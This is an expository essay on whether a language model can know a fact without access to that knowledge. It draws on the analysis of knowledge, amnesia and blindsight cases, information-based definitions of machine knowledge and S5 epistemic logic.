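# Whether a language model can know something without access to its own knowledge

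## What is meant by knowing, and by access to what one knows?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People who build or use these programs often say that a model knows things, such as the capital of France or that the Earth is round. Whether this is literally true depends on what knowing requires. One tradition, which draws on computer science and part of philosophy, defines knowledge by how a system's internal state depends on the world. On this view, even very simple devices can have knowledge. Another tradition requires more, such as a grasp of one's own reasons or knowledge that one knows. Much of the disagreement concerns access, meaning a system's relation to its own knowledge. The word covers several abilities that are easy to confuse because a healthy adult usually has all of them together.

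### Knowing that something is so

The knowledge at issue is propositional: Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* distinguishes it from acquaintance (Susan knows Alyssa) and from knowing how to do something (Susan knows how to ride a bicycle), though philosophers dispute how far knowing-how is really a separate thing. On the traditional analysis, a person S knows a proposition p if and only if

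1. p is true,
2. S believes p, and
3. S has justification for believing p.

Hardly anyone disputes the first condition, truth. Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 US presidential election, and some would have said they knew she would, but nobody knew it, because she lost. Truth alone doesn't require access, since a coin may have landed heads even if nobody checks. The second condition requires outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. The third condition, justification, excludes lucky guesses. A man who feels certain, without any basis, that a tossed coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. It is much harder to say what justification consists in, and internalists and externalists disagree about whether it can depend on things the believer cannot discover by reflection.

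Edmund Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is justified and true, but it is true only by luck, so he does not know it.

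Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, none widely accepted, and some have concluded that knowledge has no analysis of this sort. Gettier's case also shows that a person can have a great deal of access to a belief that isn't knowledge. Smith can act on his belief, state it, and give his reasons for it. He is fully conscious of holding it and would sincerely say that he knows. But he doesn't know, because his belief matches the fact only by accident. The case doesn't settle whether someone can have knowledge without such access.

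Everyday speech is often less demanding than the three conditions. In an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The natural way to find out is to count the students who answer "Vienna", without asking how they came by the answer. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a lightweight sense in which true belief is enough, while others regard such talk as loose. Most of those who accept the lightweight sense think there is also a stronger one, and that theories of knowledge are about the stronger one.

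### Five kinds of access

At least five things go by the name of access:

- Use: the fact guides what the system does, as when someone turns left because the station is on the left.
- Report: the system can state the fact when someone asks.
- Second-order knowledge: the system knows that it knows the fact or, where it does not know it, knows that it does not.
- Privileged access: the system can learn about its own states by a route closed to everyone else, as people seem to do when they notice that they have a headache.
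- Conscious awareness: the fact figures in the system's experience, so that there is something it is like to have it in mind.

The case of Eugene Pauly, known in the medical literature as E.P., shows that a person can know something while having very little access to that knowledge. A viral infection at around the age of seventy destroyed almost all of his medial temporal lobe, and afterwards he could hold on to new information for no more than a minute or so. *The Habit Loop*, the first chapter of Charles Duhigg's book *The Power of Habit*, describes a visit by the neuroscientist Larry Squire after Pauly and his wife had moved to a new home in San Diego. Squire asked him to sketch its layout, and Pauly could not show where the kitchen or the bedroom was. When Squire asked how he got out of his room in the morning, he said he wasn't really sure. Shortly afterwards he stood up, walked into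 the hallway and opened the bathroom door. In The Irish Times' *A trip down memory lane needn't be so difficult*, Joshua Foer recalls a walk round the block on which Pauly found his way but could not have named the street he was on.

The man could use his knowledge of where his house was to find it, but he could not have reported that knowledge by giving the address. He also seems to have lacked second-order knowledge, since he thought he did not know the answer when Squire asked him the question.

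*Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows* (Franz, 2005) describes an experiment by Squire and his colleagues that gives stronger evidence than a few anecdotes. E.P. and another amnesic patient, G.P., saw the same eight pairs of objects in repeated sessions over several weeks, and had to pick the "correct" object from each pair. At the start of each session, neither man remembered having done the task before. By the end, they were choosing correctly 95 and 100 per cent of the time, and wondering aloud how they did it. When the experimenters asked one of them how he knew which object to choose, he pointed to his head and said that "somehow or another the hand goes for it". He was finding out what he had learned by watching his hand, as the experimenters were.

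A critic could say that E.P. knew how to get to the bathroom but did not know that it was off the hallway. This objection has some force, because Squire attributes the performance to habit memory, which he believes depends on a different part of the brain from the memory people can put into words, and a habit may be little more than a tendency to turn one way at a certain door. Either way, E.P. could act on the layout but could not describe it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain-injury studies, describes a similar patient, K.C., who did about as well as healthy people on most tests of spatial memory and navigation but could not describe in detail the neighbourhood where he had lived for almost forty years.

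A person can also report something they know without knowing that they know it. The philosopher Colin Radford imagined Albert, who is taking a quiz on English history and thinks he does not know when Queen Elizabeth died. He correctly answers 1603 and gets many of the other questions right, while supposing that he is guessing. Radford held that Albert knows the date, because he learned it once and never forgot it, even though he does not believe it. Some critics reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly. Others reply that he does not know it, because he has no justification for it from his own perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel which found that many ordinary speakers react to such cases as Radford did.

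Suppose Albert now gets his marked paper back, sees the score and concludes that he knew the dates after all. He has gained second-order knowledge, but not by privileged access, since his teacher could draw the same conclusion from the same paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides privileged access into two claims, that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure and that people get some of it by a method only they can use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it more loosely, as being in a better position than anyone else to know one's own mental states. Gilbert Ryle held that if people know themselves better than others know them, it is because they are always around to observe their own behaviour. That advantage satisfies the looser definition but involves no private method.

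Psychology experiments also suggest that people can be wrong about why they prefer something. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, people said they preferred one product for its quality, although the products were identical and the preference apparently came from their relative positions. Wilson later limited the conclusion to the unconscious causes of people's choices, leaving open how well people know their current states.

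Blindsight is the clearest case of missing conscious awareness. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have a blind area in their field of vision, and when an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they say "Nothing". Yet when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some of them are reliably right. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1994), the philosopher Ned Block warns against quickly inferring from such cases that conscious experience is what makes information available for reasoning and action. These patients lack conscious experience of the line, and they also cannot reason freely from what their brains have registered or act on it unprompted, but the absence of both does not show that one produces the other.

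Block calls this availability "access-consciousness", which is a confusing name here. It includes much of what the list above calls use and report, but excludes the kind of guessing that blindsight patients can do. Stoljar (*In Praise of Poise*) points out that Block describes the information as "poised" for use in reasoning, action and speech, so it need not actually be used. Use and report in general are also abilities that need not be exercised. For example, someone who knows where the station is but keeps quiet about it can still report it.

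### What there is inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Other software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Repeating this process produces an answer one token at a time.

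The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. In the first and longest phase of training, a program shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text leaves traces of many facts in the weights, because a model predicts text better if it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. After that, the weights ordinarily stay the same for every user and every question.

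Activations are the intermediate results of running the model on one particular text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which uses its own weights to transform them. The final layer yields a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

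A model's knowledge of a fact might be in its weights, which stay the same across prompts, or in its activations, which change with the prompt. Knowledge in the weights would remain even when no one is using the model, much as a sleeping person still knows where she lives. The activations exist only while the model is processing something to which the fact may be relevant.

Researchers can record a model's activations and look for information in them, often with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. To build a probe for truth, they run the model on many true and false statements and save the activations for each. Training then assigns a coefficient to each activation so that the weighted sum tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also sorts statements that were not used in training, the activations carry information that distinguishes the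 true statements from the false ones in the test. However, the model's later layers may not use that information, and the information may not be about truth. The probe may depend on something that accompanies truth in the chosen statements, such as familiar wording. The probe is also separate from the model, so reading its output does not add to what the model can do or say.

### The thermometer and the model that answers "Paris"

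On the information-based view of knowledge, an ordinary wall thermometer can know the temperature of a room. If it works properly, it reads 20 degrees only when the room is at 20 degrees, and on this view that is enough for knowledge. But the thermometer has almost no access to what it knows. The reading doesn't even guide anything the thermometer does, though it would guide the heating if someone wired the thermometer to a boiler to make a thermostat.

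The second is a language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. It passes the test that Hawthorne's imaginary teacher gave the students, and researchers have used much the same test on models. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". One problem with the test is that a model may put Berlin in that gap and Hamburg in a reworded version of the sentence.

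Suppose, though, that the model answers "Paris" however the question is worded. Then it appears to have report. It probably has use as well, since a request for a rail itinerary ending in the French capital will produce one that ends in Paris, without the model ever stating that Paris is the capital. If asked whether it knows the capital of France, it will very likely say yes. That is weak evidence of second-order knowledge, because the model learned from text in which many people who know such things say so. It is even harder to tell from a conversation whether the model has any privileged access to its own states, or any conscious awareness.

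Which of these kinds of access, if any, must a system have in order to know something? Every answer has a drawback. If knowing requires report, E.P. did not know where his bathroom was. If it requires second-order knowledge, Albert did not know the date of Elizabeth's death, and young children know nothing at all if, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* says, they lack the concept of knowledge and so cannot know that they know. If it requires conscious awareness, we cannot answer the question about Paris without establishing whether language models are conscious, which nobody currently knows how to do. If it requires no access at all, the thermometer may well count as a knower, which some people find absurd and others readily accept. One intermediate position is that knowing requires only use, in which case the thermostat might know the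 temperature of the room while the thermometer on the wall does not.

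## How can a thermometer or a computer know anything?

A program that runs a heating system might store the sentence "The room is at 20 degrees." A wall thermometer has only a column of liquid, or a voltage, whose level depends on the temperature. In the 1980s several computer scientists came to think that the thermometer was the better model of what a machine knows, and they worked out a definition of knowledge to fit it.

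### Stored sentences and informative states

*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. In the approach then dominant in artificial intelligence, which Rosenschein called the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or if that sentence follows from other stored sentences in a suitable logic. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by how the machine's state is related to the state of its environment over time. The person describing the machine still uses logic, but the machine itself need not contain any formulas.

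A robot is often too slow to be useful if it has to keep a database up to date with a changing world and deduce each fact it needs from that database. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a way to avoid this delay by doing the deductions in advance. The designer writes down in logic how the environment behaves and which conditions the robot should keep track of. A compiler then turns this description into a circuit that updates its state in a fixed time at every clock tick.

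One of their examples is a register that holds a single bit and a number. If the bit is on and the number is 14, the register carries the information that someone named Fred is at least 14 years old. If the bit is off, it carries no information about him, whatever the number. Suppose that people can vote from age 18 in every situation the designer considers possible. A register with the bit on and the number 20 then also carries the information that Fred can vote, even though nothing in the machine represents voting.

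A machine can therefore carry information without storing a sentence that states it. Storing a sentence also doesn't guarantee that the machine has the information, since a database may still contain "The door is shut" after someone has opened the door. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) applied the idea to single logic gates by treating each component of a circuit as an agent and working out what information passes between them.

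### The definition

A version exact enough to calculate with comes from Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986). They consider a system of components in an environment. The components may be sensors, robots, computer processes or people. Each component i has a local state lᵢ, which is its internal condition so far as the model records it. A global state s consists of the state e of the environment together with all the local states:

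s = (e, l₁, …, lₙ)

Two global states s and s′ are indistinguishable to component i, written s ~ᵢ s′, if i has the same local state in both. Knowledge is then truth throughout the indistinguishable states:

i knows p in s if and only if p is true in every possible global state s′ such that s ~ᵢ s′.

Whatever a component knows in this information-based sense is true, because it must hold in every global state the component can't distinguish from the actual one, and the actual state is among them. The definition also excludes beliefs that are true only by luck. Gettier's Smith was right by luck about the man with ten coins in his pocket. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, he would have been in the same state of mind but his belief would have been false, so he does not know it on this definition either.

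Two situations are "indistinguishable" to a component if it is in the same state in both. The word is a little misleading, since it suggests that the component tries to tell the situations apart and fails. The definition does not mention belief, justification or reasoning, and it does not require the component to use or report what it knows. Fagin and colleagues call the notion external and intend it for a designer reasoning about a system. They write that a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense of knowledge.

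That is too strong, and a later textbook by the same three and Yoram Moses is more careful. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) says only that it does not assume that agents compute their knowledge or can necessarily answer questions based on it. Some systems can, such as the knowledge base the book describes, a program that receives facts about the world and then answers queries. It should answer "Yes" if it knows the statement is true, "No" if it knows the statement is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. A knower may therefore be able or unable to report what it knows. A separate notion, algorithmic knowledge, covers what a system can work out from its own state.

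### A thermometer that rounds down

Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees from 0 to 40, and a digital thermometer displays it rounded down to a multiple of 5. The environment's state is the temperature, and the thermometer's local state is the number on the display. There are 41 possible global states but only nine local states.

The room is at 22 degrees, so the display shows 20. It would show the same at any of these temperatures:

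{20, 21, 22, 23, 24}

The display shows 20 only when the room is at least 20 degrees and below 25, so the thermometer knows that the temperature is in that range. It also knows that the room is above freezing. The room is at exactly 22 degrees, but the thermometer does not know this, because the display would also show 20 if the room were at 21. For the same reason, it does not know that the temperature is an even number, though it is.

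How much the thermometer knows depends on the reading. In a room at 3 degrees it shows 0, and it does not know that the room is above freezing, because it would also show 0 at 0 degrees. In a room at 40 degrees, it knows the temperature exactly. It knows this only because the example rules out temperatures of 41 to 44 degrees, at which it would also show 40. The device is no more precise at the top of its scale than elsewhere.

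Two thermometers can know more together than either does alone. Suppose the temperature is 24 and a second thermometer in the room rounds down to a multiple of 4. The first display shows 20, so the temperature could be anything from 20 to 24. The second shows 24, so it could be anything from 24 to 27. Only 24 fits both readings, so the pair knows the temperature exactly. Rosenschein and Kaelbling rely on the general rule that if one part of a machine carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the two together carry the information that p and q. Engineers can then design the parts separately and be sure that what each part knows will still hold when they assemble them.

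Now suppose that the first display sometimes sticks, and that one possible situation is that it has stuck at 20 while the room is at 3 degrees. The temperatures at which it may show 20 are now:

{3, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24}

The thermometer no longer knows that the room is at least 20 degrees, because its display can stick at 20 when the room is at 3. It still knows that the room is above freezing and below 25. If the display could also stick at 20 when the room is at 0, the thermometer would no longer know that the room is above freezing either.

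Even when the room is at 22 degrees and the display is working, the thermometer no longer knows that the room is at least 20, because the display could have stuck. The room, the reading and the mechanism on that day are the same as in the first version of the example, and only the other possible situations differ. A warning light that always came on when the display stuck would restore the knowledge, because a reading of 20 with the light off would then occur only between 20 and 24 degrees. This assumes that the light cannot fail too.

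### Who decides what is possible?

Information-based knowledge is therefore a relation between a system's state, a fact and a set of possible situations. Once someone has chosen the set, whether the system knows the fact is an objective matter, but the system's state does not determine which set to choose.

In the work on situated automata, the designer decides what counts as possible. Rosenschein and Kaelbling start with every way the values in a system and its surroundings could vary over time, then count as possible only those consistent with the laws of nature and the intended constraints. Fagin and colleagues likewise treat a system as a set of runs, each a complete way the system could develop.

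The choice of runs can change what a machine knows without changing anything stored in it. Suppose someone has told a knowledge base one true fact, q, and nothing else. If people may tell it any truths in any order, it knows q and whatever follows from q. *Reasoning about Knowledge* also considers a rule that if another fact, p, is true, people tell the knowledge base p first. A modeller who accepts this rule leaves out the runs that break it. In the remaining runs, if the knowledge base receives q first, it knows that p is false, although nobody has told it anything about p.

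The set of possible situations has to include the actual one, so the choice of set is not arbitrary. Suppose an engineer assumes that displays never stick, while looking at one that has stuck at 20 in a room at 3 degrees. She will wrongly conclude that the thermometer knows the room is at least 20 degrees. It is harder to say which situations that never happen should also be in the set. For example, someone could replace the display with a card that has "20" printed on it. If only the actual situation counts as possible, every object knows every truth, but if every physically possible accident or trick of this sort counts, hardly any instrument knows anything about its surroundings.

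Engineers usually decide which faults a device has to cope with based on what they want it for. The same thermometer may know that a room is at least 20 degrees when the question is whether to turn on a radiator, but not when the question is whether a batch of vaccine is safe to use, because the second question requires considering more faults. These two claims don't contradict each other, since each is relative to a different set of faults. But it is misleading to say that the thermometer knows, or doesn't, without mentioning the set.

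An alternative is to require only that the fact be very probable, given the system's state. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report work on a version of this, which met the difficulty that a condition may be highly probable given the state of one component and highly improbable given the states of the others. For example, a thermometer showing 20 may make it 99 per cent likely that the room is at least 20 degrees, while a second thermometer showing 0 makes it very unlikely. The knowledge of separate parts then can't simply be added together, as it could for the two thermometers that round down. Someone also still has to choose which situations count as possible and how often each occurs, because the probabilities depend on both.

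### Dretske on information and belief

The philosopher Fred Dretske arrived at a similar relation through the mathematical theory of communication. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises his book from two years earlier. On his account, a signal carries information about a condition at its source if the signal's properties depend lawfully on that condition. Dretske regards such information as perfectly objective, so smoke would carry the information that there is a fire even if nobody were there to see it.

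The book defines this using probabilities. Roughly, a signal carries the information that the boiler pressure is high if the probability of high pressure is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. Because the probability must be 1, a gauge that is right 99 per cent of the time does not carry the information. Like the phrase "every possible situation" in the definition by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, this requirement allows no exceptions, and it raises the same question of which situations to include. Dretske answers that some things, such as the sound wiring of a gauge, belong to the fixed channel along which information flows, and that a merely conceivable fault in them is not a relevant alternative. This gives a rough principle for choosing the situations, though people can still disagree about whether a given fault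 is merely conceivable.

Unlike the computer scientists, Dretske also requires a belief. He had already required one in his earlier theory of perception. Encyclopedia.pub illustrates that theory with someone who sees that the soup is boiling. The soup must look a way it would not look unless it were boiling, and the person must believe on that basis that it is boiling. In the later theory, perceptual knowledge is an internal state that depends on information and has that same information as its content. An attendant who reads the gauge knows the boiler pressure. The gauge supplies the information but does not know the pressure, because it has no beliefs.

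Dretske denies that the gauge believes what it shows, roughly because its state does not single out one thing as the content of a belief. A thermometer that shows 20 carries the information that the room is at least 20 degrees, but also that it is above freezing, that it is below 25, and that the circuits behind the display are in a certain condition. A person can pick out one of these and ignore the rest. Someone worried about the pipes, for example, might notice only that the room is above freezing. So what Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call knowledge is closer to what Dretske calls information than to what he calls knowledge, which is more demanding.

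### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it.

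McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes only three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. It does not believe that it has beliefs, and McCarthy can say it believes the room is too cold without claiming that it understands what "too cold" means.

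The philosopher John Searle thought this absurd. In a passage of *Minds, Brains, and Science* that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. He says he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and he admires McCarthy's courage in answering: too hot in here, too cold in here, and just right in here. This isn't much of an argument, because McCarthy had already said in print that he chose the example partly as a provocation, and that one can understand a simple thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it. He used it because it is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing beliefs involves.

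McCarthy found that describing thermostats in terms of beliefs had some use. The same description applies to all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms, and it can help in finding faults. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve that kept the controller from shutting off the hot water. Neither thermostat was mistaken, but he had still used the two hypotheses to work out which parts to check.

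These hypotheses also allow for false beliefs, which the information-based definition leaves out because a system can know only what is true. If a display is stuck at 20 in a room at 3 degrees, McCarthy can say that the device believes something false, but the definition of Fagin, Halpern and Vardi lets us say only that it doesn't know the room is at 3 degrees. *Reasoning about Knowledge* acknowledges this limitation and suggests that for some purposes it is better to speak of what a knowledge base believes, which one can model with a slightly different relation between global states.

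McCarthy also discusses a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer might find that description helpful. So he does not require knowledge to guide anything. On the intermediate view that knowing requires use, cutting the wires would destroy the thermostat's knowledge, even though it would still respond to the temperature exactly as before.

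### Does nearly everything know something?

An obvious objection to the information-based definition is that it implies far too many things have knowledge. For example, a stone left in the room long enough will reach the temperature of the air. If we count the stone's temperature as its local state, then by this definition the stone knows when the room is at exactly 22 degrees, because it would be at a different temperature if the room were. The digital thermometer on the wall does not know this. Even an object with only one possible state knows whatever is true in all possible situations, such as that 17 is a prime number.

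The objection is less serious because the definition doesn't make everything know the same things. The thermometer in the example knows that the room is at least 20 degrees but not that it is at 22, and a single fault would be enough for it to lose the knowledge it has. Nearly everything knows something under this definition, but most facts that people care about are known by very few things.

McCarthy responds to the problem of the stone in terms of belief. He writes that to have information "we must have a space of possibilities", and that an ascription of belief should distinguish the machine's present state from others it might have been in. Among ascriptions that account equally well for what a thing does, he prefers the one with the fewest beliefs. A stone that never changes and does nothing therefore gets no beliefs, because there is nothing for them to explain.

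The case for ascribing beliefs is much stronger for complicated machines. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. If it refuses to run someone's job, perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota or has just had a turn. People can often check such guesses without knowing much about how the program works. Someone with a complete listing of the program could in principle predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs, but people usually can't observe its exact state, and a full simulation might be a billion times too slow.

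*Reasoning about Knowledge* defends its own notion of knowledge in a similar way, saying that it is useful "to ascribe knowledge even to wires". In one of its examples, a sender S transmits a single bit to a receiver R over a connection that may lose messages. When R receives the bit, R knows its value, because R is in that local state only in runs where the bit has that value. S does not yet know that R knows, since S would be in the same state if the message had been lost. S knows this once R's acknowledgement arrives. If S stops sending before then, R may never get the bit, so the engineer can give S the rule to keep sending until it knows that R knows. This rule states the purpose of the messages, and the engineer can write it before deciding the details of the two programs.

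However, usefulness cannot be part of what makes an ascription of information-based knowledge true. If it were, the stone would start or stop knowing the temperature of the room as people's interest in it changed, and the relation would not be objective even after someone had fixed the possible situations. It is better to accept that the stone knows the temperature, and that usefulness determines only when this is worth mentioning. The claim that the stone knows that the room is at 22 degrees is then not very surprising, because it means only that the room is at 22 degrees in every possible situation in which the stone is in its present state.

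A critic may then ask why the textbook uses the word "know" rather than Dretske's phrase "carries the information". The textbook answers that its usage matches at least one way people use the word. When engineers say that one process in a network does not know that another has failed, they often mean only that the first process could be in its present state even if the second were working. Fagin and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to say such things of inanimate objects. The way engineers talk shows only that the definition fits at least one use of "know", not that people mean the same thing when they say that Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Whether a reliable thermometer is a good model of human knowledge is a separate dispute.

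The word "know" does have one practical advantage over talk of information, which is that it can be nested. "S knows that R knows the bit" is short and clear. Without "know", we would have to say that in every possible situation where S is in its present state, R is in some state that it would be in only if the bit had the value it has.

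## Does the logic S5 describe this kind of knowledge?

On the information-based definition, a thermometer that knows the room is above freezing also knows that it knows this, and when it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Both principles hold in the modal logic S5. Halpern (1996) notes in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* that people who study distributed computer systems and game theory routinely use S5 to reason about knowledge. Many philosophers think S5 is wrong about people, who often don't realise how little they know.

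### The four axioms

Let Kp mean that a component knows p. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". S5 has four axioms about knowledge, which hold for any statements p and q:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | (Kp ∧ K(p → q)) → Kq | If the component knows p, and knows that if p then q, it knows q. |
| T | Kp → p | Whatever the component knows is true. |
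| 4 | Kp → KKp | If the component knows p, it knows that it knows p. |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the component does not know p, it knows that it does not know p. |

The names are historical, and the letter K stands both for an axiom and for knowledge. Axiom 4 is positive introspection, which philosophers also call the KK principle, and axiom 5 is negative introspection. Two rules of inference also let us infer q from p and p → q, and infer Kp if p is a theorem. Together with axiom K, these rules imply that a component knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including many it could never work out.

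Axiom 5 applies to false statements as well as true ones, which is easy to miss. In the chapter *Epistemic Logic* of his textbook *Logic 2*, Schwarz points out that if he told you his neighbour doesn't know that Schwarz has a pet aardvark, you would infer that Schwarz has one. But the formula ¬Kp does not imply that p is true. If Schwarz has no aardvark, the neighbour does not know that Schwarz has one, and by axiom 5 the neighbour knows that he does not know it.

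Axiom 4 is redundant because it follows from the other three, so anyone who accepts K and T but rejects positive introspection must also reject negative introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains that people often list axiom 4 anyway because it expresses an important principle.

### Why a thermometer satisfies both introspection axioms

Because it depends only on whether a component's local state is the same, indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. This means that it has three properties:

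- It is reflexive: the component has the same local state in s as in s.
- It is symmetric: if it has the same local state in s as in s′, it has the same local state in s′ as in s.
- It is transitive: if it has the same local state in s as in s′, and in s′ as in s″, it has the same local state in s as in s″.

An equivalence relation sorts the global states into groups that don't overlap, here one group for each local state. The component knows p in state s if and only if p is true throughout [s], the group that contains s. Axiom T holds because s is in [s]. Axiom K holds because if p and p → q are both true throughout [s], then q is too. The introspection axioms hold because [s′] = [s] for every state s′ in [s].

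*Proof of axiom 4.* Suppose the component knows p in s. Then p is true throughout [s]. Take any state s′ in [s]. Since [s′] = [s], p is true throughout [s′], so the component knows p in s′. Therefore "the component knows p" is true throughout [s], which means that in s the component knows that it knows p.

*Proof of axiom 5.* Suppose the component does not know p in s. Then p is false in some state t in [s]. Take any state s′ in [s]. Since [s′] = [s], t is also in [s′], so the component does not know p in s′. Therefore "the component does not know p" is true in every state in [s], so in s the component knows that it does not know p.

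The thermometer that rounds down to a multiple of 5 shows 20 at any temperature from 20 to 24. At each of these temperatures it knows that the room is at least 20 degrees, so at 22 degrees it knows that it knows this. It doesn't know at any of these temperatures that the room is at exactly 22 degrees, so at 22 degrees it also knows that it doesn't know this.

The thermometer has no part that inspects its other parts. Once someone has fixed the possible situations, what the thermometer knows depends only on its display, so any statement about its knowledge is true in all the situations with that display or in none of them. Schwarz calls the names "positive introspection" and "negative introspection" misleading, and for the thermometer they are. Neither axiom requires self-awareness, and satisfying both is no evidence of it.

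A component needs no acknowledgement to know what it knows itself, but knowing what another component knows is harder. In the example of the lossy connection, the sender needed an acknowledgement before it knew that the receiver knew the bit.

The same reasoning applies to Albert, who thought he was guessing when he gave the date of Queen Elizabeth's death. Suppose that, because of what he once learned, his brain would not be in its present state unless she had died in 1603. Then he knows the date in the information-based sense, and by axiom 4 he knows that he knows it, though he would sincerely deny both. An observer who could examine his brain closely enough might discover all this without his help, so Albert's knowledge that he knows the date isn't privileged access. He learned something from his quiz paper that he could use and report, but he can't use or report what he knows merely by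 axiom 4.

Negative introspection also has a limit. The thermometer knows that it doesn't know the room is at 22, but it cannot know both that the room is at 22 and that it doesn't know this. Knowing both would require knowing that the room is at 22, which would make the second part false.

### Alice, Bob and the rain

The S5 axioms hold for every system that fits the information-based definition, but in some systems further principles hold that don't follow from S5. Fagin and colleagues worked out when this happens. If nothing restricts how a system may behave, every state of knowledge consistent with S5 can arise in some system, and S5 is complete, meaning that every formula that holds in all systems can be proved from S5. Under certain natural restrictions, some of these states can't arise.

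In their example, two robots, Alice and Bob, observe the weather and then send each other honest messages. Neither forgets anything. Let p be "It is raining in San Francisco", and suppose p is the only relevant fact about the environment. Could Alice be in the following state of knowledge?

¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A((p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p))

Alice doesn't know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob doesn't know that it is not. This situation is consistent with S5 and doesn't sound strange. A detector that reliably beeps in the rain but sometimes beeps in dry weather too would not produce it, because if the detector stayed silent on a dry day, Bob would know that it was not raining. A detector that sometimes fails to beep in the rain would not produce it either, because Bob might then not know that it was raining.

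The robots cannot get into this state. Suppose Alice is in it and it is not raining. Then neither robot knows that it is not raining. But Bob could truthfully tell her, "I don't know that it's raining." Alice would conclude that it was not raining, because if it were, Bob would know. The two of them would have ruled out rain just by talking, although neither could rule it out beforehand, and Fagin and colleagues argue that this is impossible. So it must be raining. The same argument applies in every situation where Alice has the information she has now, so it is raining in all of them, which means she knows it is raining. This contradicts the assumption that she does not know.

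The robots can't rule out rain by talking, because each robot's observations are compatible with rain. If they observe the weather independently and it has no effect on their messages, there is a possible situation in which it is raining and both have made exactly these observations and sent exactly these messages.

The argument needs three assumptions. The robots remember everything, their initial observations depend only on the weather and not on each other, and the weather doesn't affect what happens afterwards. For systems that meet all three, Fagin and colleagues add an axiom about pooled knowledge, which is what someone could infer from all the components' information together. If I stands for pooled knowledge and e for one complete state of the environment, the axiom is:

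I¬e → (K₁¬e ∨ … ∨ Kₙ¬e)

In these systems, if the components can jointly rule out a state of the environment, at least one of them can rule it out alone. The two thermometers in the room at 24 degrees are an example. Neither knows the exact temperature alone, but together they do, because each wrong temperature is ruled out by at least one of them. With this principle added as an axiom to the usual S5 axioms for pooled knowledge, the logic is again complete for these systems. The axiom adds nothing when there is only one component, because there is no other knowledge to pool.

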